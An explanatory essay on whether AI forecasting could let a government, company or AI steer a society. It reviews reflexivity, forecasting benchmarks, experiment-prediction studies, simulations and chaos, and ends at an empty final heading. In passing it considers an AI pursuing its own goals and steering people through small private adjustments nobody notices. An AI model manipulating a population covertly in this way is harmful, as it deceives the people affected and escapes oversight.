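# Could an AI that forecasts populations better than any human steer societies, or would people's reactions defeat it?

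## What would it mean for an AI to steer a society by forecasting it?

Governments, companies and political campaigns try to forecast what large numbers of people will do, such as how they will vote, what they will buy and whether they will take a vaccine. Artificial intelligence is becoming good at this. By October 2026 the best specialised AI systems scored 68.8 on a public index of forecasting accuracy, against 68.9 for the typical superforecaster (a person with a proven record as one of the most accurate human forecasters), as Harford (2026) reported in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* An AI may eventually predict how whole populations will behave better than any person or institution can.

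Steering a society means moving some outcome for its population towards a chosen target. A government, a company that owns the AI, or an AI pursuing its own goals might use the AI's forecasts to do this. The main objection, which is older than computers, is that people notice what others predict about them and do to them, learn from it, and change their behaviour. A pattern that held while nobody used it may therefore stop holding once somebody does. Social scientists call this reflexivity, meaning that social outcomes depend on what people believe, including what they believe about the forecasts and policies aimed at them.

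### From forecasting to steering

The argument that forecasting a society gives the power to steer it has four steps. Suppose an AI's owner wants a government to win re-election.

1. The AI forecasts what the population will do, here how people will vote if the owner leaves things alone.
2. It forecasts how the population would respond to each action open to the owner: a tax cut in the spring, say, or an advertising campaign, or a change in what a popular news app shows its readers.
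3. The owner, or the AI on the owner's behalf, chooses the action whose expected result lies closest to the target.
4. Somebody carries the action out, which takes reach: a hold on tax policy, money for advertisements, or control of the app.

In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat the work of intelligence as a combination of predicting and steering. They argue that minds with the same starting information tend towards the same predictions as they improve, because there is only one reality to check the predictions against, but that their goals have no similar reason to converge. For example, two rival campaigns with equally good AIs would agree on the state of the race and push it in opposite directions.

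Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a critique of the book, objects to using one word for both abilities. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps predicts commuting times but cannot clear the traffic. Steering also takes feedback, memory, persistent goals and some way of acting on the world. This objection is fair against any argument that infers control directly from accuracy. It is weaker against the four-step version, which lists choice and reach as separate requirements and allows that either may be missing. A human owner can also supply what the software lacks. For example, a city government with Google Maps' forecasts and the power to close a lane might want to empty a road.

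Forecasting what people will do is also different from forecasting how they would respond to an action. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, expects an AI that clearly beat today's prediction markets to be better at devising policy too. He may be right, but this doesn't follow from accuracy alone, because most questions on prediction markets are about what will happen, while policy depends on what difference an action would make.

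### Plain, conditional and causal forecasts

A plain forecast gives the probability of an event, such as a 50% chance that the government wins the election. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if another event happens, such as a 62% chance that the government wins if the economy is strong on election day. A causal forecast predicts what an action would change compared with not taking it, such as how many percentage points a tax cut now would add to the government's chance of winning. People can easily mistake a conditional forecast for a causal one, and the example of an invented country shows the harm this can do.

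In this country, half of all elections fall in calm years and half in years of crisis abroad. A crisis disrupts trade and also makes the government unpopular. Voters pay no attention to the economy.

| | Calm years | Crisis years |
|---|---|---|
| Share of elections | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a strong economy | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that the government wins | 70% | 30% |

In a hundred hypothetical elections, half are held in calm years and half during a crisis abroad. The government wins 70% of the calm elections and 30% of the crisis ones, whether the economy is strong or weak. But the economy is strong in 40 of the calm elections and only 10 of the crisis ones, so the government wins 31 of the 50 elections held in a strong economy (62%) and 19 of the 50 held in a weak one (38%). A forecaster who gives those two percentages is perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match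 the frequencies. Yet a government that cut taxes to strengthen the economy, hoping to gain those 24 points, would not improve its chances. A strong economy is a sign of a calm year, and a tax cut does not end a crisis abroad. The treatment effect, which is the average difference an intervention makes to an outcome, is therefore zero.

Real voters may well reward prosperity, but the conditional forecast doesn't establish how much, and more conditional forecasts of the same kind and quality wouldn't either.

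Plain forecasts are still useful. They show a campaign which districts are close and therefore worth the effort. They also help people prepare. A company that foresees a change of government, for example, can get to know the opposition early, but it is adapting to the outcome without influencing it. An actor that wants a particular outcome needs a causal forecast to choose between its options, because only a causal forecast compares what would happen if it acted with what would happen if it didn't.

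A causal forecast about people has to include their reactions. If voters see a tax cut just before an election as a bribe, it will win fewer votes than the same cut did years earlier, when nobody suspected a motive. Reflexivity therefore affects causal forecasts, the kind that steering most depends on.

### Public and private forecasts

People can react to a forecast only if it reaches them in some form. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani separated private predictions from public ones, a distinction that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) take up in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of how predictions change what they predict. People know about a public forecast that concerns them and can change what they do, but they don't know about a private one. Publishing a forecast can push the outcome toward the forecast or away from it, although the economist Oskar Morgenstern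 argued in 1928 that publication, given enough authority and reach, necessarily invalidates an economic forecast.

A self-fulfilling forecast is one whose publication makes its outcome more likely. The standard example is a bank run. A bank lends out much of what its customers deposit, so it cannot repay all of them on the same day. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) described an imaginary Last National Bank, which was sound in 1932 until a rumour spread that it was insolvent. Enough depositors believed the rumour and queued for their money that the bank was ruined by the end of the next day. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. In his stricter usage, the belief must also be false at the start.

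Traffic forecasts, by contrast, are often self-defeating, meaning that publishing them makes their outcomes less likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that if a navigation service announces that a route is clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up. Merton mentioned this type of forecast in a footnote, calling it a "suicidal prophecy", but left it aside.

A forecast can fulfil itself even when people notice what is happening and reason well about it. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), the sociologist Michael Biggs defines the term more narrowly, requiring that at least some of those involved fail to see how their own belief produced the result. That may be right for the strict concept. But a depositor who understands bank runs perfectly still has reason to join the queue if others are joining it, since the last in line may get nothing. The objection from reflexivity therefore holds only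 if people's best response, once they notice what is happening, moves the outcome away from the target.

A forecast can steer people successfully even when their reactions make it wrong. A city that wants an empty road for an ambulance convoy could announce terrible congestion there. Drivers would stay away, leaving the road clear and the forecast wrong. Somebody who wanted the Last National Bank to fail could publish a false forecast of its failure and see it come true. A record of accurate public forecasts may therefore come partly from predicting well and partly from influencing what happened. Merton also saw that the prophet of the bank's collapse will cite the collapse as proof of having been right all along.

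The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz argues more broadly, in the book *Prophecy* (2026), that predictions are often "power moves disguised as quests for knowledge" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews' *Prophecy*). In *The best books on Prophecy*, an interview with Nigel Warburton, Véliz called predictions "closer to veiled commands" than to descriptions. Someone who announces that there will soon be no jobs for computer scientists is telling students not to study computer science. On this view, a prophecy has power largely because people believe it. Oedipus, for example, would probably not have killed his father if he had laughed at the oracle and stayed in Corinth.

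The thesis fits confident public claims about jobs or technology well. It fits private forecasts less well, because people can't obey a command they never hear. A private forecast affects people through what its holder does. For example, a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a certain film and puts it at the top of the page, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it, even though the visitor never sees the prediction. An AI could steer a population in the same way, and people would then have to react to its actions or guess at the forecasts behind them.

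### Asimov's psychohistory

Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories, first published in a magazine between 1942 and 1950, imagine a science that does all this on the scale of a galaxy. The mathematician Hari Seldon uses "psychohistory" to predict the fall of an empire and to plan what should follow. Psychohistory applies to large masses of people, not to individuals, and it requires that the population "be itself unaware of psychohistoric analysis" (Asimov, quoted in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Psychohistory*).

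The condition of size has a simple statistical basis. When people act independently, their personal quirks cancel out, so a large crowd is far easier to predict than any of its members. If *n* such people each do something with probability *p*, the share who do it varies around *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For an even choice among 10,000 people, that is half a percentage point. For the roughly 75 billion people Asimov had in mind, it is less than a thousandth of a point.

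In a large population, individual oddities cancel out only while people act independently, and a forecast that everyone hears influences them all. If it moves each person's probability of doing something by two points in the same direction, the expected share of people who do it also moves by two points, however large the population is. Seldon relies on secrecy to prevent this shared reaction.

The plot challenges both conditions. A mutant called the Mule, who can control other people's emotions, upsets Seldon's plan, so one individual with enough reach can matter even among billions. Later sequels reveal that a hidden conspiracy of mind-controlling robots has been overseeing history and helping the forecast come true.

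Secrecy is also harder for someone who steers a society than for someone who only watches it. A forecast can be kept private, but voters can see a tax cut and may work out what it was for. A small change in the order of items on a news app is much harder to spot. The philosopher Catherine Greene, in Daily Philosophy's *Asimov's Psychohistory*, mentions another way out, which is to forecast both what people will do and how they will respond to learning what others expect of them. Greene offers this as an optimist's hope. Whether it would work depends on how well a forecaster can predict those responses, which remains an open question.

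### Where an attempt to steer could fail

The AI's forecasts may be too poor to steer a society. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They argued that chance limits how accurate such forecasts can be, and that people are already close to the limit. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, rejects the prediction as baseless. Poor forecasts would hamper steering even if people did not react to the forecasts or the steering.

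Unstable patterns are a different problem, because the forecast is accurate only until somebody uses it. In Greene's example, once it is widely known that people take eye contact as a sign of honesty, conmen practise it and it stops being a reliable sign. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar criticism of the models that governments used to choose economic policy. An AI could have an excellent record on past data and still go wrong the first time its owner acted on its forecasts.

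Even with good forecasts and stable patterns, the available ways to influence people may have little effect. This limit, like poor forecasting, has nothing to do with reflexivity. Suppose the best possible advertising campaign would shift two votes in a thousand. An AI that knew this exactly could tell its owner which very close races to spend on, but the campaign couldn't change the result in the others. More computing power would make the estimate more precise without shifting any more votes.

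Some may also oppose the steering deliberately. Drivers who crowd onto a clear road spoil the traffic service's forecast only because they are trying to get home, but a rival party, a court, a regulator or a competing AI may set out to defeat an attempt at steering because of where it leads. Véliz recommends something like this as a civic habit, drawing on Hannah Arendt's point that when a would-be murderer predicts a death, arguing about the prediction is useless and the right response is to rescue the intended victim. But people have to know about the steering to oppose it, and an actor who steers through small private adjustments may give nobody a reason to look for it.

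## How accurately can AI forecast events and the effects of interventions?

By late 2026 the best AI systems forecast events about as well as the best human forecasters, and they predict, with small errors, the results of many experiments on people. Steering a society depends most on forecasting how an action would affect all of it. The evidence on how well AI does this is more limited and less favorable.

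### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

The accuracy scores that Harford reported for AI systems and superforecasters come from ForecastBench, a benchmark that Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced in *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024). ForecastBench asks only about events that haven't happened yet. As the research organisation Epoch AI points out, this removes the risk that a model has already seen the answer in its training data.

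Software generates half of the questions, called dataset questions, from regularly updated statistics on subjects such as share prices, the economy and armed conflict. The other half, called market questions, come from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on future events or submit probabilities for them.

For each question, the benchmark squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% for an event that happened has a squared error of 0.04. The index is 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the average squared error, adjusted for how hard the questions were. The scores below are the ones Harford gave in October 2026.

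| Forecaster | Index | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Always certain and always right | 100 | 0 |
| Typical superforecaster | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary person | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Language model with no special tuning | just over 61 | about 0.15 |
| 50% on every question | 50 | 0.25 |

Harford explains that a forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't, so a score near 69 doesn't mean that 69% of the forecasts were right. It is much better than guessing would earn, but well short of the 100 a forecaster would get by knowing every outcome. Even an ideal forecaster would probably score below 100 because some events depend on chance, though nobody knows how far below.

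In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model compare their reasoning and produce a final forecast. The institute found no statistically significant difference between its accuracy and the superforecasters' (p = 0.41, where a value below 0.05 would count as significant). The same was true of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. By the institute's count, parity came nine months after *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) noted that the statistician Nate Silver expected it in 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen in one or two.

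However, the superforecasters in this comparison answered their questions in the summer of 2024, and the AI systems have been answering different ones since. The institute adjusts statistically for differences in difficulty, but it admits that the adjustment grows less reliable with time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Until those results arrive, it is fair to conclude that the AI systems forecast about as well as the superforecasters, but not that they forecast better.

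### Do the systems add anything to the market price?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasting services, raised a different objection in *Not So Fast* (2026). On market questions, the benchmark shows forecasters a recent market price, and a system could do well by copying it. Forecasts by the model GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this objection, but anyone can check it against the public data.

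*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 423,396 forecasts on market questions with the market's own prices. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None demonstrably beat it after a correction for the few winners that so many tests would produce by luck. The comparison is slightly harsh, because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, while the forecasters saw a price ten days older. But 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries also scored no better than they would have by submitting that older price unchanged.

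Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Either would have passed the test if Dominus had run it on that entry alone (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017, respectively). Because both were already central to the dispute, these results give some reason to think they add information to the market price. Like the AI, the superforecasters could see that price, so comparing the two is fairer than Good Judgment's objection implies.

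A market price is hard to beat because it pools the knowledge of many people. But an AI that only matches a public price gives its owner no information that rivals can't get for free, so its advantage would have to come from the far larger number of questions that have no market. The evidence on how well AI forecasts without a market price is mixed. The benchmark's own baseline models, which lack the tools of the specialised systems, score about 68 on market questions when they see the price. Without it they score 51.5, barely better than answering 50% every time. On dataset questions, however, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters in the institute's preliminary results in July. The institute thinks these questions may suit language models, because answering them well depends on looking up a lot of data and working out how often similar things have happened.

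### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs a regular match between ten of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Metaculus reports that in the spring 2026 match, both teams answered the same 99 questions, on subjects from petrol prices to whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the bot team by its results on separate questions, so that bots could not get onto the team by being lucky in the match itself.

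The score for each question compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to the outcome. If the event occurs, the bots score 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* is the bots' probability and *h* is the human professionals'. For example, if the bots gave 45% and the professionals 50%, the bots lose about 10.5 points.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the latest result: professional forecasters beat a team of selected AI bots by 0.26 points per question, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.935). A gap that size is like the professionals giving a 50% probability to what happened and the bots giving 49.9%. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points, or 50% against 41%. Individual professionals still took the top four places in a ranking of all the professionals and bots. The result also depends heavily on picking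 good bots, since a team of all 274 would have lost by 12 points.

AI systems are also doing well in open competition. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, counted five AI agents in the top ten of Metaculus's summer cup in August, including the one in first place. De Neufville works with a company that makes such agents, but wrote a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people.

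Good average scores can hide a weakness on particular subjects. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI did solve one. This miss alone proves little, since events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, but a run of misses in the same direction is more serious. It may mean that these forecasting methods work less well when the future stops resembling the past. An attempt to change a society in an unprecedented way could run into the same difficulty.

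### Predicting the results of experiments

Steering a society depends on the effects of interventions, and experiments can test forecasts of those effects. Researchers randomly assign people to different treatments, so any difference between the groups beyond chance must come from the treatment. An AI can predict the result before it is published.

The best-known test comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. It used survey experiments, in which different groups read different texts and then answer the same questions. The language model GPT-4 played a representative sample of Americans, answering as people who had read one text and as people who had read another. The difference between the average answers was its predicted effect. The final version, published in *Nature* in 2026 with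 Ashokkumar as first author, covers 70 experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 human participants. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects (at 0.85 in the working paper) and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorized results can't explain it.

A high correlation shows that the model ranks effects well, but not that it gets their size right, because someone who predicted double every true effect would also have a perfect correlation. GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects. A campaign choosing between ten messages could still use its ranking, but would have trouble judging whether the best message was worth paying for. The correlations were lower in a second set of 15 "megastudies", large experiments that compare many interventions at once, although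 pooled experts did no better.

Newer models seem to be better at predicting the size of effects. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models without web access the plans that economists had registered before running their experiments, then compared the forecasts with results that came out after the models' training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations across 862 forecasts from 21 papers. A simple benchmark, which predicts for each paper the average effect found in the others, had a median error of 0.082. On an exam where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, those errors would be 0.8 and 1.2 points.

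Vivalt also asked the models for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, and wider ranges went with larger errors. Users could therefore get a fair idea of which forecasts to distrust from the width of the ranges.

Astra did beat the benchmark, but partly because the task was easy. Most effects in the sample are small, so always predicting zero would often be close. Astra's average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero. Its mean error (0.098) was almost double its median error because it missed a few results badly. Vivalt also notes that studies with detailed public plans may be the easiest to forecast.

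These errors matter more when someone uses the forecasts to choose between many actions. The action with the highest predicted effect is more likely than most to be one whose effect the AI has overestimated, so its actual effect will tend to be smaller than predicted, even if the AI's errors average out across all the actions.

### Simulated populations and digital twins

GPT-4's imaginary Americans are a simple simulated population. Some researchers build "digital twins", which simulate particular real people. Vivalt cites work by the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues, who use digital twins to predict how people on job-training programmes would have fared without the training. Nobody can observe that outcome, but it is needed to estimate the training's effect. Someone who wanted to steer a society could use a good enough simulation of it to test tax cuts and advertising campaigns before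 introducing them.

But a simulation can describe people well and still be wrong about how they would respond to an intervention. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this on an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries that compared 11 ways of changing people's views and behaviour on climate change, such as telling them how many scientists agree about it. Three language models received the profiles of the real participants and answered on their behalf. On a 100-point scale, the models missed individual answers by 24 to 26 points on average, compared with 23 to 24 for two standard regression models. But they misestimated the effects of the interventions by about 9 points, roughly twice as much as the regressions did.

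Making simulated answers more realistic could make estimates of treatment effects worse. When Li and Ji showed the models answers from similar people, the simulated answers moved closer to the real ones, but the effect estimates got worse in eight of nine cases. A developer without experimental results to check against would have chosen that version as the best.

The models' errors came partly from making people too consistent. Among the human participants, belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with action, measured by the work they did to get trees planted. Among the simulated participants the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 with one prompting method. A model that links beliefs and actions this closely will predict that a message that changes beliefs also changes behaviour, but in real people it often doesn't.

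Li and Ji used small, older models, and larger ones may do better. Training can also help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on data from 210 experiments with about 400,000 participants. In studies the model hadn't seen, its simulated answers were 36% better aligned with human ones. But Li and Ji found that this kind of alignment is a poor guide to treatment effects, so a developer would still have to test the effects separately.

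People in a society also talk to each other, which the experiments described so far mostly leave out. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated an earlier study in which groups of people discussed foreign-policy problems, with some groups deciding as equals and others advising a leader. In one task, describing the same response to an epidemic in terms of lives lost rather than lives saved made people more willing to gamble. Groups of GPT-4o agents showed the same tendency. Across three tasks and both types of group, the simulated and human effects had the same direction in five of six comparisons.

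The simulation did not accurately predict how responses would differ between people. Zhu and colleagues checked 108 combinations of treatment and personal characteristics, such as whether a person's ideology changed their response. In 91 of them, neither the simulated nor the human results showed a significant difference. The two disagreed in the other 17, so they never showed the same significant difference. An actor who wants to send each group of voters the message that works best on them would need to predict these differences. The simulation used GPT-4o, an old model, and real differences are often small and hard to detect even with human data, so the result shows only that nobody has yet demonstrated the ability here.

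### When everybody else adjusts

An ordinary experiment changes things for a few hundred or a few thousand people and leaves the rest of society as it was. Suppose a city gives 500 unemployed people an interview course and the share of them who find work rises by ten points. Some of the jobs they get would have gone to other applicants. If the city then trains every unemployed person, most of the gain could vanish because the number of vacancies may barely change. A mayor who used an AI's prediction of the trial to plan the citywide programme could therefore overestimate its effect, even if that prediction was perfect.

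Political experiments have the same problem. A rival party doesn't respond to an advertisement that a researcher shows to a thousand people in a survey, but it may well respond to a national campaign. Experiments capture how participants react to the treatment, but they usually miss the reactions of employers, competitors, journalists and voters outside the study. They also rarely last long enough for people to learn what someone is trying to do to them.

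Vivalt's sample contains a little evidence on larger-scale policies. Of the 39 studies that passed the first stage of selection, 37 used some form of randomisation, and the other two examined bans on phones in schools and restrictions on buying sugary drinks with food assistance. Two studies are too few to establish how well an AI predicts the effects of such policies, let alone those of a change in a whole economy.

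### Conditional questions and replayable worlds

Conditional forecasts of real societies would be closer to what a government wants to know. Alexander writes that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions around the end of 2025 and found that it did significantly worse on them than on plain ones. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions in November 2026. They were working on a better test.

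Even a perfect conditional forecast wouldn't establish what an action would cause. Alexander describes a possible solution in which the AI forecasts many more combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations, far too many for people to forecast but manageable for an AI. In the invented country, a forecaster who also considered crises abroad would see that a tax cut wouldn't help.

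This works only with the right variables. Leaving out the crisis brings back the false 24-point gain. Including something that the action changes can hide a real effect. For example, if a tax cut wins votes by making people feel richer, comparing only voters who feel equally rich will make it look useless. Companies already sell forecasts of this type. *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, FutureSearch's guide for customers, directs them to a separate "decision" tool when they control the condition. Alexander knows of no studies of how well combining many conditions works.

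It is hard to see how anyone could score forecasts of an intervention's effects in the real world, because when a government cuts taxes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The institute's researchers therefore used simulations, including Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. They can save a game, change one thing, and play on from that point many times.

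Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, paused eight Freeciv games at turn 60 and ran each one forward 1,000 times to get close estimates of the probability of later events. They gave 24 language models a written report on each game and asked for forecasts. Then they revealed one fact about what happened later and asked again. When the fact should have changed the probability by more than five points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change so badly that, on average, learning the fact did not improve their accuracy. No model beat a forecast based only on how often the event happened in other games.

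Those forecasts were conditional. Lee and colleagues tested causal forecasts by asking models how many of 5,000 people in a simulated epidemic would fall ill if some received a vaccine on day 21. More capable models did better, and all 23 models compared beat the modest standard of a forecast that ignored the vaccine. In forecasts of the epidemic without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat standard epidemic equations. The researchers used each model's lowest reasoning setting, so these results probably understate what the models could do with more reasoning.

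In *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) let 11 models reason at greater length and directly tested how well they predicted the effects of interventions in Freeciv. The researchers changed one thing in a saved game, such as the money in a civilisation's treasury or its attitude to a neighbour, and compared the result with an unedited run. They also made placebo edits that should have had almost no effect. Their accuracy measure is 1 for a perfect prediction of the change and 0 for predicting no change. Most models predicted the direction of the effects better than chance, but nine of the eleven scored below −0.3 in the main setting, which is less accurate than assuming that the edits did nothing. The models changed their forecasts about as much for the placebos as for the real edits. Models that were good at plain forecasts were not reliably good at predicting the effects of edits.

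These results look much worse than Vivalt's, perhaps because the models had fewer relevant examples to learn from. Economists have published thousands of experiments from which a model can learn how large an effect usually is. It has far less evidence about the effect of doubling a treasury in an unfamiliar game. If this explanation is right, AI will judge familiar policies in familiar settings better than new ones, and an ambitious attempt to steer a society is likely to involve new policies.

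A strategy game is also a crude stand-in for a society. Li and colleagues found that overall scores on their benchmark track performance on real forecasting leaderboards. That is a reason to take the benchmark seriously, but the leaderboards consist mainly of plain forecasts, so they can't confirm the causal part. Lee and colleagues found that the models set their upper estimates too low in long games. Outcomes should have exceeded a given level at most 25% of the time, but did so in 56% of cases. This weakness carried over to historical figures on measles in the United States.

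Better knowledge of how the world works can improve forecasts. When Li and colleagues gave one of the models tools and a manual, its score on the size of effects rose to 0.13, where predicting no change scores zero. The manual combined the game's rules with patterns from 447 other game worlds. A government can study other countries and its own past, but it has no rulebook for its society and can't replay an election to see what a different tax policy would have done.

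## Is there a limit to social prediction that no intelligence can pass?

AI systems now match the best human forecasters on many questions, but it is unclear how much better they could get. Some limits on prediction would hold even if every forecast stayed secret and nobody reacted to it. An AI that reached these limits would stop improving no matter how much computing power it had.

### Chaos and the forecast horizon

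A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Two copies of the atmosphere that differ only by a slight breeze will have almost the same weather tomorrow and quite different weather in a month. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) that chaos limits what even an unlimited intelligence can predict, because every instrument has finite precision and quantum physics rules out perfect measurement. They say weather simulations are useful for about ten days, after which a guess based on the local historical climate is more accurate.

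If an error starts at *e* and doubles every *d* months, it reaches *e* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size *E*, which happens after *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*) months, the forecast horizon. Suppose errors in predicting a party's support double every two months, and a forecast is useless once it is off by ten percentage points.

| Error in measuring support today | Doublings until the error is 10 points | Forecast horizon |
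|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 6.6 | 13 months |
| 0.0001 points | 16.6 | 33 months |
| 0.0000001 points | 26.6 | 53 months |

If errors double every two months, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by about ten doublings, or twenty months, and the next thousandfold improvement adds only another twenty. Improvements that large are also hard to achieve. A poll's sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of people asked, so a pollster who now asks 1,000 people would have to ask a billion to make the error a thousand times smaller.

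We don't know whether societies behave like this. The two-month doubling time is invented, and nobody has equations for a society as reliable as the physics of air. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that inherent unpredictability is harder to prove for messy systems than for textbook ones. Many social processes also shrink small errors. If a supermarket orders too little bread on Monday, it orders more on Tuesday, and by Friday the shortage has no effect. Other processes magnify small errors, as when a few hundred votes decide who governs a country. The horizon therefore probably differs a lot between questions, and for some it may be decades away.

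Chaos may also limit predictions about individuals. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, and Heninger and Johnson think this probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. If so, even a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person. They admit that nobody knows how much chaos in neurons affects what people do. Commenters on their essay replied that human manipulators already succeed without such predictions, and that an agent that can keep intervening may not need long forecasts.

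### Averages and single events

Averages can be predictable even when single events are not. A meteorologist can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but can predict that July will be warmer than January. An insurer doesn't know which drivers will crash next year but has a good idea of how many will. Steering a society often requires only aggregate forecasts like these, since a government trying to reduce road deaths doesn't need to know whose lives it will save.

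Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of chaos in which even averages are unpredictable. In one, the averages drift unpredictably. In the other, the system can settle into any of several patterns, depending on how it starts. A country that might end up as either a democracy or a dictatorship could be an example, because statistics from its democratic years would be a poor guide to life under a dictator.

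Averages also become less predictable when people copy each other, because their individual quirks no longer cancel out. To observe this directly, researchers would have to rerun history several times, which is impossible for a country but possible for a small music market.

### The Music Lab experiments

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned some visitors to see only the names of the bands and songs. It assigned the rest to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads.

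The researchers ran this experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in random positions. The second time, each world listed its most downloaded songs first, which strengthened the influence of other people. Each world had about 700 participants.

The researchers measured unpredictability as the difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds and all songs. A song that took 10% of downloads in one world and 4% in another, for example, had a difference of six points. The shares differed more between worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no download counts, and the differences between worlds were larger still in the second experiment. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity in the group without counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

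A forecaster who knew everything about the songs and the crowd's general taste would have had to make the same prediction for all eight worlds, and couldn't have been right about all of them. Salganik and colleagues concluded that such markets have "inherent limits on the predictability of outcomes", however much skill or information anyone has. Their experiment supports a slightly narrower claim, because the worlds had similar crowds but different individuals, who arrived in a different order. An AI that knew every visitor's taste and place in the queue might have predicted more. Nobody has such information about a national market, so the limit is still serious for forecasts made before a product goes on sale.

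Early sales can make a market's outcome much easier to predict. In *Predictive Analysis for Social Processes II*, Colbaugh and Glass (2009) modelled a market with two products, in which the next customer chooses product A with probability β*π* + (1 − β)*f*. Here *π* is A's appeal without social influence, *f* is its market share so far, and β is the weight that customers give to appeal. If *π* is 0.5, *f* is 0.7 and β is 0.2, the next customer chooses A with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 66%. When the products were equally appealing and social influence was strong, there was a substantial chance of a roughly even split and also of one product dominating. But if the products were still level after a short early period, the chance that either would later dominate was at most about one in a thousand.

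In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) repeated the original experiment with 2,930 new participants, 63% of them aged 35 or over, and got similar results. In *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017) showed ten science stories to 1,621 people in 16 worlds. Some worlds ranked the stories by popularity and others by quality, meaning the share of readers who recommended a story after opening it. Among worlds that displayed popularity, the results varied significantly less when stories were ranked by quality (p < 0.01).

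The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of the quality ranking. The software calculated quality from all 16 worlds together, so the worlds that used this ranking showed the stories in the same order at any given moment, which would tend to make their results alike. Even so, the unpredictability in the Music Lab came partly from the design of the site, and someone who controls the design can reduce that unpredictability.

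The same process is harder to show outside an experiment. *Wide Social Influence and the Emergence of the Unexpected* (Arvidsson, Hedström and Keuschnigg, 2025) used Spotify data to estimate how people influence each other's listening. Influence that broadened people's tastes could lead a population to end up listening to different music from what its members had liked at first. The evidence for this population-wide effect comes from simulations, not from real listeners.

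### The Fragile Families Challenge

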